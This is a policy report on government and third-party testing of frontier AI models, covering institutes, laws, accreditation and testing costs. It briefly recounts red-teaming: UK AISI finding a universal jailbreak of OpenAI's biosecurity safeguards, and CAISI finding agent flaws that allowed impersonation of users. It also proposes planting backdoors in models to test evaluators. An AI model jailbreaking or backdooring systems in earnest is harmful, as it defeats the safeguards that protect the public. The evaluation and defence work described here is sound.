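Coming last on a leaderboard can embarrass a company, but only a government can require it to have its product tested. Governments can test models with their own staff, require developers to have their models tested by others, or check that the testers are competent (accreditation). So far they have done a good deal of testing, have only begun to require it, and have hardly started on accreditation.

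### The British and American institutes

UK AISI and CAISI do similar work under different conditions. CAISI is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The American entries in the table come from that story and from NIST's May 2026 statement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The British entries come from UK AISI's own publications and from *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

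| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Give governments evidence about the risks of frontier AI, especially to national security and public safety | Be the industry's main contact in the US government for testing, and assess abilities that matter for national security |
| Legal basis | No statutory power to obtain models | Voluntary agreements, drawn up under directives from the commerce secretary |
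| Access | Before release, by agreement with developers | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Reported output | Over 30 models from November 2023 to 2025 | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of models still unreleased |
| Publication | Trend reports and selected studies | Had stopped by November 2026 |

The two totals aren't comparable, because UK AISI counts models and CAISI counts evaluations, and one model may need several.

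UK AISI was also slow to publish. For its first two years, it shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has since become more open. In one study, it found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this figure to estimate how long defenders have before an ability now behind a company's safeguards becomes available without them. The institute also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, so small evaluators don't have to write their own.

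The two institutes released a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, and a more recent one found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports. NIST, CAISI's parent body, had meanwhile announced a separate platform that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

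### What only a state can supply

Some of the best evidence about where an attacker would get stuck is secret, and UK AISI describes access to it as the extra benefit of having state bodies run evaluations. For instance, an intelligence agency might know that a group has the equipment for an attack but lacks one skill. Testers with that information can check whether a model supplies the skill, while a private evaluator has to guess from published cases.

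CAISI gets some of it through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies who comment on evaluations and sometimes take part in them. Its agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments. Private contractors can have secure rooms and cleared staff too, but only a government can grant the clearances and decide who sees the intelligence.

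The best public evidence for state testing, however, doesn't depend on secrets. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects from the summer of 2025. In the first, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. The testers initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after more work they showed that a skilled attacker could have impersonated the user on other websites in about 50% of attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

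In the second project, UK AISI spent several months testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. It had access to unreleased prototypes, a helpful-only model, OpenAI's internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, OpenAI made fixes, and testing resumed. By the end, the institute judged the protections substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker first.

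The account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in reporting flaws it fixed. It is still good evidence that repeated testing improves a product more than a single test before launch. It is weaker evidence that the testers had to work for a government. Nothing in the account required classified information, so a private team with the same skills and access might have found the same flaws. CAISI's classified work may well be harder for a private team to match, but the public can't judge it.

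### Access that depends on permission

UK AISI learned in 2026 that its access to models can depend on a foreign government as well as on the companies. In a letter published in September, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. According to reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name all of them, and ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology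 must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

The parliamentary committee lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British policy. Such powers would help with products sold in Britain, because a company that refused access could lose the British market. They would help less with a model that an American company uses only internally, particularly if the US government had told the company not to share it.

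The British government has promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but its October plans were vague. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports.

CAISI has had trouble with its own government. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre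 more influence and money.

So far there is little evidence of interference. The former officials described a change in who receives reports, and the story doesn't mention any altered results. But outsiders could not notice an altered result while CAISI publishes nothing.

### A secret threshold for hacking

Other American agencies are involved besides CAISI. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires agencies to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical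 infrastructure. The order may not be read as making this a compulsory licence.

Thirty days is about 21 working days, so the American maximum is close to the 20-day minimum in the EU's code of practice. That is a reasonable period for a hacking test if developers grant it. But the order covers no other danger, so it would not apply to a model that is under the hacking threshold but could help someone make a pathogen.

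The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it didn't release the document, the measurements or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

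Keeping the test tasks secret is sensible, but it doesn't justify hiding how the process works. Without revealing any tasks, the government could say how many models it has tested, how long each test took and how developers can challenge a result.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related criticism that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments and that cleared officials make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and don't rely on developers for money, but they depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be a better check on developers than on the NSA.

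### Europe and the international network

Unlike the other two institutes, the European Commission's AI Office is backed by a statute. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can ask for access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

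In this system, developers carry out the routine assessments, with outside evaluators under the code of practice, and the AI Office can test a model itself when it doubts the result. The office therefore doesn't have to test every model, but it still needs enough skilled staff to recognise a doubtful result.

The international network of government institutes has no comparable power. UK AISI says the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on best practice. Common methods make it easier for one country to use another's results, which helps governments that can't get early access, but only if the country with access shares its results.

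### What developers have to do, and by when

U.S. states have passed binding laws, while the federal government has relied on promises. The table below shows how each measure affects outside testing.

| Measure | Status | Outside testing or audit | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but don't have to use any | In force since January 2026 |
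| New York RAISE Act | Law | No annual audit; developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Annual independent audit of compliance | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor or evaluator checks the company's internal controls | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
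| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals in Congress | Government evaluations | None yet |

California's law requires a large developer's report on a new model to state whether and how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days.

New York allows only 72 hours for such reports. Its act covers companies that develop large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That maximum is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue, so harm to a company's reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

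Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The clause, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, requires a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with its duties under that section of the law. One of these duties is to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks.

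A compliance audit checks whether a company kept the promises in its framework, not how dangerous its model is. A company could pass with weak promises, which is a real possibility because the median framework in Stelling and colleagues' 2025 study scored only 18%. The audit should still be useful because it would expose a company that quietly dropped a promised test, and the company couldn't skip the audit in a bad year. To learn how dangerous the model is, a regulator would also have to require capability and safeguard tests.

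### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the White House announced on 3 December for parts of this plan.

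- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Companies can therefore hire an auditor a month before they have to settle the standards the auditor will check. That could help if auditors make the standards stricter, but an auditor who helps write a standard would then partly check its own work. None of the announced deadlines is for finishing or publishing an audit.

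The accord isn't legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't name a common auditor or a single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on the audit's scope, which leaves the conflicts of interest described earlier in place. The accord is still an improvement for companies that had no outside check on their internal controls, and it gives journalists and legislators specific dates to ask about. Mascellino reports that the signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

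### Proposals in Congress

Three major federal proposals would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals in Congress differ most in how much they would require before a release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would be harder to remove than METR's team at Anthropic, whose access the company can end at any time. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress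 passed it in spring 2027, they would not begin until autumn 2028.

Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but it is unclear what they will do about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because they want to keep the subject for their own committees. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto them. Developers would be unwise to plan around any of the three texts as they stand.

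### How other industries check their testers

When a law requires an independent audit, someone has to decide who is fit to do it. Certification is a statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is a statement that a tester is competent to carry out particular tests. A licence is the legal permission a tester must have to do the work.

Laboratories that test drinking water, toys or steel usually seek accreditation under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory lists the exact tests it wants accredited. It must show that its methods work, that it can estimate the uncertainty of its measurements, and that its staff are competent and free from pressure over results. Assessors from an accreditation body visit, watch the staff work and return periodically. The laboratory also takes part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample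 to many laboratories and compares their results. A laboratory that does badly must find out why and can lose its accreditation.

ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, which relies more on professional judgement. An inspector might decide whether a lift or a pressure vessel is safe to use. The standard's 2012 edition sorts inspection bodies by independence. A type A body has no link to those who design, make, sell or use what it inspects. A type B body is a separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation.

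Both approaches could suit AI. A safeguard test with fixed requests, a set number of attempts and a known grading error resembles laboratory work. An embedded assessment is closer to an inspection, because the evaluators decide what to examine as they go. An evaluator might therefore need one accreditation for its benchmark and another for its embedded assessments.

Proficiency testing is probably the most useful idea to borrow. A government institute could train a model with a hidden ability or a planted backdoor, give it to several evaluators and see which ones find it. This would directly measure whether an evaluator can detect such problems, which a security certificate or a declaration of interests cannot show.

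### What exists for AI

There appears to be no accreditation scheme yet for organisations that test frontier models. The nearest standard, ISO/IEC 42006, is for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. The EU's AI Act provides for approved bodies to check certain high-risk products, but not general-purpose models. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 covers evaluators' independence, but evaluators fill in its checklist themselves.

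*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends that national authorities, such as the AI safety institutes, certify or accredit evaluators. NIST, CAISI's parent body, would have a head start because it already runs a voluntary programme that accredits laboratories, including those that test voting machines and encryption products.

The main obstacle is that accreditation needs settled methods. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. For example, testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. After its first year, UK AISI thought the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe. That is a good reason not to certify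 models yet, but a weaker reason not to accredit testers, because an accreditation can be limited to one well-understood test.

The United States has taken a less formal approach. In February 2025, what was then the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale's research laboratory would develop the tests together. Developers of any size could then have Scale test a model once and choose to share the results with government institutes around the world.

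This was a sensible way to reach companies too small to have their own agreement with the government, but it wasn't accreditation in the usual sense. The government picked one company, and neither the announcement nor FedScoop's report includes criteria for rivals to qualify. The planned tests included mathematics, reasoning and coding, which are less urgent than misuse. Developers could also keep bad results private.

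In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale. A formal scheme would have needed a rule for a tester that becomes nearly half-owned by a company it might have to test. It is unclear how many developers used the arrangement.

### State testers, licensed testers or voluntary agreements?

The argument for state testing is that governments have secret knowledge, public money and the power to act. If a state institute finds that a model can break into hospital systems, its government can warn the hospitals the same day. The Associated Press compares AI with cars, which the US government crash-tests before sharing the results with the public. Crash testers can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer, and drivers can look up the result, but AI testing lacks both. Government institutes could already test public AI products and open-weight models without the developer's permission and publish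 the results. They could keep using negotiated access for unreleased models.

Licensed private testers could run far more tests than a government can. Scale AI argued in 2025 that without them, governments would have to build costly facilities and still wouldn't meet demand. The argument served Scale's interests, but the shortage of testers since then supports it. A licensed evaluator also risks losing its licence, not just the developer's goodwill.

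However, Arthur Andersen's accountants were licensed too, so licensing would need rules on who chooses and pays the tester. It could also shut out small teams with new methods. There is also disagreement about whether evaluators should need a licence at all. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not have required one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

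Tlaie and Farrell suggest making outside assessment compulsory first for the most powerful models and the riskiest uses. Some people object that there aren't enough evaluators for compulsory assessment, but Tlaie and Farrell reply that waiting would let weak habits become industry norms. Starting with a narrow rule seems right, since a rule for half a dozen companies needs far fewer testers than a rule for the whole industry.

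Voluntary agreements can change as quickly as the models do, which is the best argument for them. A law that named a particular benchmark would probably be out of date before the first audit. In their 2025 project, OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week, and OpenAI created new test configurations in response to the institute's results. A statute could hardly prescribe that kind of exchange. A company may also disclose more to a tester that cannot fine it. But voluntary agreements work only for companies that want to take part, and five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had no identifiable outside test before release.

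These approaches suit different parts of the problem. Legislators can require independent tests and publication of the results, and leave the choice of method to bodies that can revise it every few months. State testers can concentrate on weapons and serious hacking, where secret information matters most. Accredited private testers can do most other testing, while voluntary projects try out methods that nobody is ready to standardise. Proficiency tests, which check whether evaluators can detect a planted fault, could begin before any of this becomes law. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, which leaves about a year to run these tests.

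## What outside testing costs, and who can pay for it

Fees for running the models are the best-documented cost of outside testing, but often one of the smaller ones. Staff, test material and human comparison groups can each cost more, and evaluators publish much less about what they spend on them.

### A worked budget

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares AI agents on tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the API fees for the leaderboard's 242 runs at about $46,000, an average of about $190 for each run of one agent through one benchmark. Taking one agent through the whole set of benchmarks once costs a median of about $800. (The paper counts eight benchmarks, but its price list has seven, with medians that add up to $790.) Costs vary widely by model and harness. A single task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of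 software repairs, cost from $0.08 to $32, and one run on GAIA, a test of general assistance, cost as much as $2,829.

The leaderboard ran each combination of model and harness only once. Ranking 20 agents on the same benchmarks, with five runs each to get reliable results, would cost 20 × 5 × $800 = $80,000 in model fees.

The evaluator also wants a hacking test built on ten unpublished flaws in real software, so that no model can have seen the answers. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, ten flaws would add $500,000 to $1 million.

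| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees, general tasks | 20 agents × 5 repeats × $800 | $80,000 |
| Unpublished flaws | 10 × $50,000–100,000 | $500,000–1,000,000 |
| Model fees, hacking tasks | 20 agents × 5 repeats × 10 flaws × $10–100 | $10,000–100,000 |
| Specialist staff | 3 people for 6 months at $195,000–503,000 a year | $290,000–755,000 |
| Human comparison group | 2 specialists × 10 flaws × 40 hours × $150–300 | $120,000–240,000 |
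| **Total** | | **About $1.0–2.2 million** |

The team size and hours are assumptions, but the prices have sources. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports an average of about $10 per attempt at a hacking task, while some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100. The lower salary, £145,000, is the most that UK AISI pays anyone below its senior leaders, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The higher salary is the top of the range in METR's job advertisements, as reported by Business Standard.

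The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a study of AI research costs in which METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled human work. That rate may be too low for rare specialists. One estimate is that 3,200 hours of human attempts at long tasks would easily cost more than $1 million, or over $300 an hour.

Model fees make up less than a tenth of this budget, and the flaws about half. The flaws are also a poor investment, because testing a closed model through an API reveals each one to the model's developer. A responsible evaluator would then tell the software's maker, which would fix the flaw and end its use as a secret test. Keeping it secret for the next round would leave the software's users exposed. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would save the money spent on flaws, but it would let a hacking agent loose among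 real systems. Planting new flaws in private copies of real programs is safer and probably cheaper, though specialists have to make them realistic.

The table leaves out security, legal work and laboratory studies, for which there seem to be no public prices. For laboratory studies, volunteer pay is easy to estimate. If each volunteer in a human uplift study works 40 hours at $25 an hour, a 100-person study costs $100,000, and the 800-person study needed for a reasonably precise answer costs $800,000. Laboratory space, materials and supervision are extra. Legal costs probably burden newcomers most, because they have no earlier contract to copy when negotiating agreements on access, secrecy and publication.

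### Old prices and longer tasks

The leaderboard's prices include models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, so they are already dated. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports prices from June 2026 for three newer models on five software and assistance benchmarks. Running a model once through one benchmark cost between $64 and $2,270. Running all five cost about $2,700 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $3,100 for GPT-5.5 and $5,700 for a Claude model. At those prices, testing 20 agents five times each on all five benchmarks would cost $270,000 to $570,000.

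Most of that increase comes from using different benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which appears in both lists, the price per task fell from a median of $3.26 to between $1.43 and $1.87. Even this comparison is rough, because the older runs used only 50 of the 500 tasks and a different harness. On GAIA, the newer models cost from $122 to $1,305 per pass, while the older median was $140. An evaluator should therefore price a trial run on the actual models before promising a budget.

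Longer tasks raise costs much more predictably. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. These figures are only orders of magnitude, since they rise faster than the institute's own fitted curve, in which token use grows at most in proportion to task length.

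UK AISI's attempts, capped at 50 million tokens, cost $10 on average, which suggests a price of at least $0.20 per million tokens. At that rate, a billion-token attempt would cost about $200, and testing 20 agents five times each on 50 such tasks would cost $1 million. Research tasks can cost more because the agent also needs computing power for its experiments. In METR's study, each run could cost up to $10,000, so testing 20 agents five times each on a single task could cost $1 million.

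Some tests are still cheap. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a public set of 39 hacking challenges three times per model. This cost about $30 to $95 for each model that mostly attempted the work, excluding servers and analysts' time. They kept the cost down by capping most attempts at $2.10. But a cap can hide a model's ability. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% of the challenges with a cap of $0.80 and 86% with a cap of $2.10.

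The effect is larger on harder tasks. When UK AISI raised the budget for its narrow hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. An evaluator may publish a reassuring result only because it couldn't afford the larger budget. But more spending doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

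### Cheaper methods and what they lose

Staged testing saves money by dropping unpromising cases early, as FAR.AI did with weak attacks. Evaluators can also use fewer tasks, cut individual runs short or repeat them fewer times, but each method has its own weakness.

Ndzomga tested whether a leaderboard needs all its tasks. The method keeps only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to separate them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Rankings stayed mostly accurate. Even when the test involved an unfamiliar harness, the best selection method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. With 20 agents, about 19 of the 190 pairs would still be in the wrong order. Estimates of the agents' actual scores became much less accurate.

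This trade is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know which agent is better, but bad for a safety test of whether a model has crossed a threshold, because that result depends on the score. The method also drops the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability would show up first. In the worked budget, it would save at most $56,000, about 3% to 6% of the total.

Shi and colleagues keep all the tasks but stop individual runs once the outcome looks clear. They trained a small program on more than 21,000 past runs to recognise signs of success or failure, such as an agent repeating the same edit and getting the same error. The program cut 13% to 26% of the steps and predicted the outcome correctly in 89% to 97% of cases. Agents' scores changed by only one or two percentage points on average, probably in part because wrong predictions of success and wrong predictions of failure cancel out.

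The program needs a large stock of past runs on the same benchmark, which won't exist for a new private test. It could also stop a run before the model recovers. In UK AISI's March study, about 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A program trained on older agents that never recovered might have stopped those runs and recorded failures.

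UK AISI's own tool reduces repeated trials by sampling only until the estimate is precise or has stabilised. The institute's *Optimal stopping* reports that this saved 57% to 97% of planned trials on public benchmarks, such as mathematics and science questions, without affecting the scores. The institute accepts that savings will be smaller when an evaluator planned few trials. The main danger is missing rare successes, since one success in several hundred attempts may be what a safety test needs to find. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

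Of these methods, adaptive repeats seem the best fit for safety testing, because every task stays in the test and the evaluator can check the savings. The tool can run in the background during a full test and report where it would have stopped. An evaluator should try this background run first on its own tasks, especially those that models almost never solve.

Evaluators can also look for the budget at which the total cost per success is lowest. With a small budget, the cost is spread over few successes, while with a very large one, the agent wastes money on runs that have already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their hacking tests. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for comparing models, but a state that badly wants one success may spend far more.

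### Who can afford it

The organisations that do this work differ greatly in size. The staff and funding figures below are the latest available for each.

| Organisation | Money | Staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Less than a third of UK AISI's | US government |
| UK AISI | Just under $60 million a year, before an increase announced in October | More than 100 technical staff | British government |
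| METR | About $71 million in commitments, secured over six months | About 35 | Donors |
| Vals AI | $40 million raised in its latest round | 25 | Investors and developers' fees |
| LMArena | $150 million raised in its January round | – | Investors, and fees from developers and other businesses |

The figure for CAISI's budget comes from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The figure for UK AISI is based on Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reported in July that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The number of technical staff comes from UK AISI. The figures for Vals AI come from Inc. Russia, and those for the leaderboard company come from LMArena (2026). METR's commitments may cover several years of work, so they aren't comparable with an annual budget.

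UK AISI's larger budget seems to help it find more vulnerabilities. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. But CAISI may have found problems that it reported only in secret.

A university department could pay the $80,000 in model fees from an ordinary research grant, but not the whole worked budget. Universities may have an advantage in human uplift studies, since many already have laboratories, volunteers and ethics committees. A small nonprofit can afford to test public products if it already has the staff. FAR.AI's model fees for Grok and Gemini were only a few thousand dollars each. Most organisations of that size could not afford a $2 million project, but METR could pay for many such projects.

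Developers can afford far more than any of them. Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation, or 20 times CAISI's budget.

### When money is not the main limit

METR's commitments come to about $2 million per employee, but Beth Barnes said this autumn that its problem was finding researchers, not money. Hiring and funding are hard to separate, though. In an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she wrote that fundraising partly limited METR's recruiting because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. METR has since raised a lot of money and advertises salaries of up to $503,000, but it still struggles to hire. More money would presumably attract a few more people, but many of them would come from other evaluators.

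Public institutes can't compete on salary. The Star reports that many of UK AISI's staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. The institute has still built one of the largest technical teams in the field, which suggests some experts will accept much lower pay for interesting public work. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI needs money to recruit people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. Short terms could suit testing because the methods change quickly, but experience is lost each time an examiner leaves, and the examiner may join a company being tested.

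Universities are losing people too. Median salaries for professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much, according to Hashim in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Most testers come from other fields, but Hashim suspects that inside knowledge of the models attracts outside experts even more than money does, and that applies to computer scientists as well. Giving evaluators better access to the models might therefore help them keep staff.

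Without the right access, a test can be worthless however much testers spend on it. When Kassianik and colleagues gave their hacking challenges to two models, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. The runs cost $1.64 and $1.55, and neither showed how well the model could hack. To measure that, the researchers needed versions that refuse less, which only the developers could supply.

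Extra money helps most once an evaluator has both skilled staff and access to the models it tests. Until then, donors might do more good by funding staff training, or test material that several evaluators can share, than by paying for another large round of model runs.

### Donations, fees and free credits

Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent work so far. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, which brings donors together, raised about $38 million in 2024 for a joint programme by METR and RAND, and about $17 million of that went to METR. METR also lists private foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI among its supporters. Donors can fund tests that no company wants and no government has thought of. METR has also been able to turn down some money. It used to accept donations from employees of AI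 companies, within limits, but no longer does.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent fundraising success makes "insufficient" less apt for METR, but one well-funded organisation can't cover every developer and risk. Donors also tend to back evaluators they already know, which makes it hard for a new team to get started.

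A tester's income from developers' fees grows with the number of models that need testing. Vals AI charges model developers for its tests, and its revenue has grown eightfold since 2025. Its co-founder, Rayan Krishnan, compares this to students paying to take the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The comparison is only partly convincing, because one student's fee hardly matters to the exam board, while a tester may have only a handful of large customers, any of which could go elsewhere after a bad result.

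LMArena also sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. By December 2025, four months after the service began, sales were running at more than $30 million a year. Companies will clearly pay for testing, but mostly to measure how useful models are. Vals AI, however, also covers hacking and biosecurity. A developer has less reason to buy a test that could delay its own product, so fees alone probably won't fund the tests developers least want.

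Free model credits, which METR uses heavily, cover the cost of running models but not salaries. Developers can provide them cheaply because running a model costs less than the price they charge customers. Each developer's credits work only on its own models, so an evaluator that relies on credits can thoroughly test models from generous companies but can barely test the rest.

Governments accept credits too. *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, says Britain's new biosecurity programme will get £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the companies provide the full amount, they will contribute more than the taxpayer, at least at list prices. To limit their influence, the government could fix the amount in advance and keep enough cash to buy access if a company withdraws.

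### Public budgets

Public money can pay for tests that no customer wants, but it depends on politics rather than on the developer's goodwill. CAISI received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, while the models it tests became far more capable. A bill in the House of Representatives would give it $20 million a year. The sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

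Britain is moving faster. In October the government announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute still can't offer most recruits more than £145,000, so it may find some of the money easier to spend on computing than on staff.

Governments can get around their own pay limits by funding outside evaluators. UK AISI has supported METR, which also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. Such grants are a sensible use of public money where the work doesn't need secret intelligence. They would be more useful if they covered several years, because an evaluator can't hire good people on a six-month grant.

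### A pooled fund or a levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Their model is Germany's TÜVs, inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners set up an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV.

Under the proposal, each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Leading companies spent between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with what large American companies pay for financial audits. If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would receive $150 million a year, 15 times CAISI's budget. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.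 Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period.

The fund would cost the companies little, and it would end the direct payments that make evaluators dependent on the companies they test. But the formula would have to count rent as well as capital spending, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending of its own. Companies could also argue about which data centres serve general-purpose AI. A charge based on the computing power used to train and run models would be harder to avoid, though someone would have to verify the figures.

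The proposal also relies on companies volunteering. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. A company that stays out would avoid both the contribution and the testing. A compulsory levy would stop companies from avoiding the contribution, but it would need legislation, and a company could still refuse to give the fund's evaluators deep access unless the same law required it.

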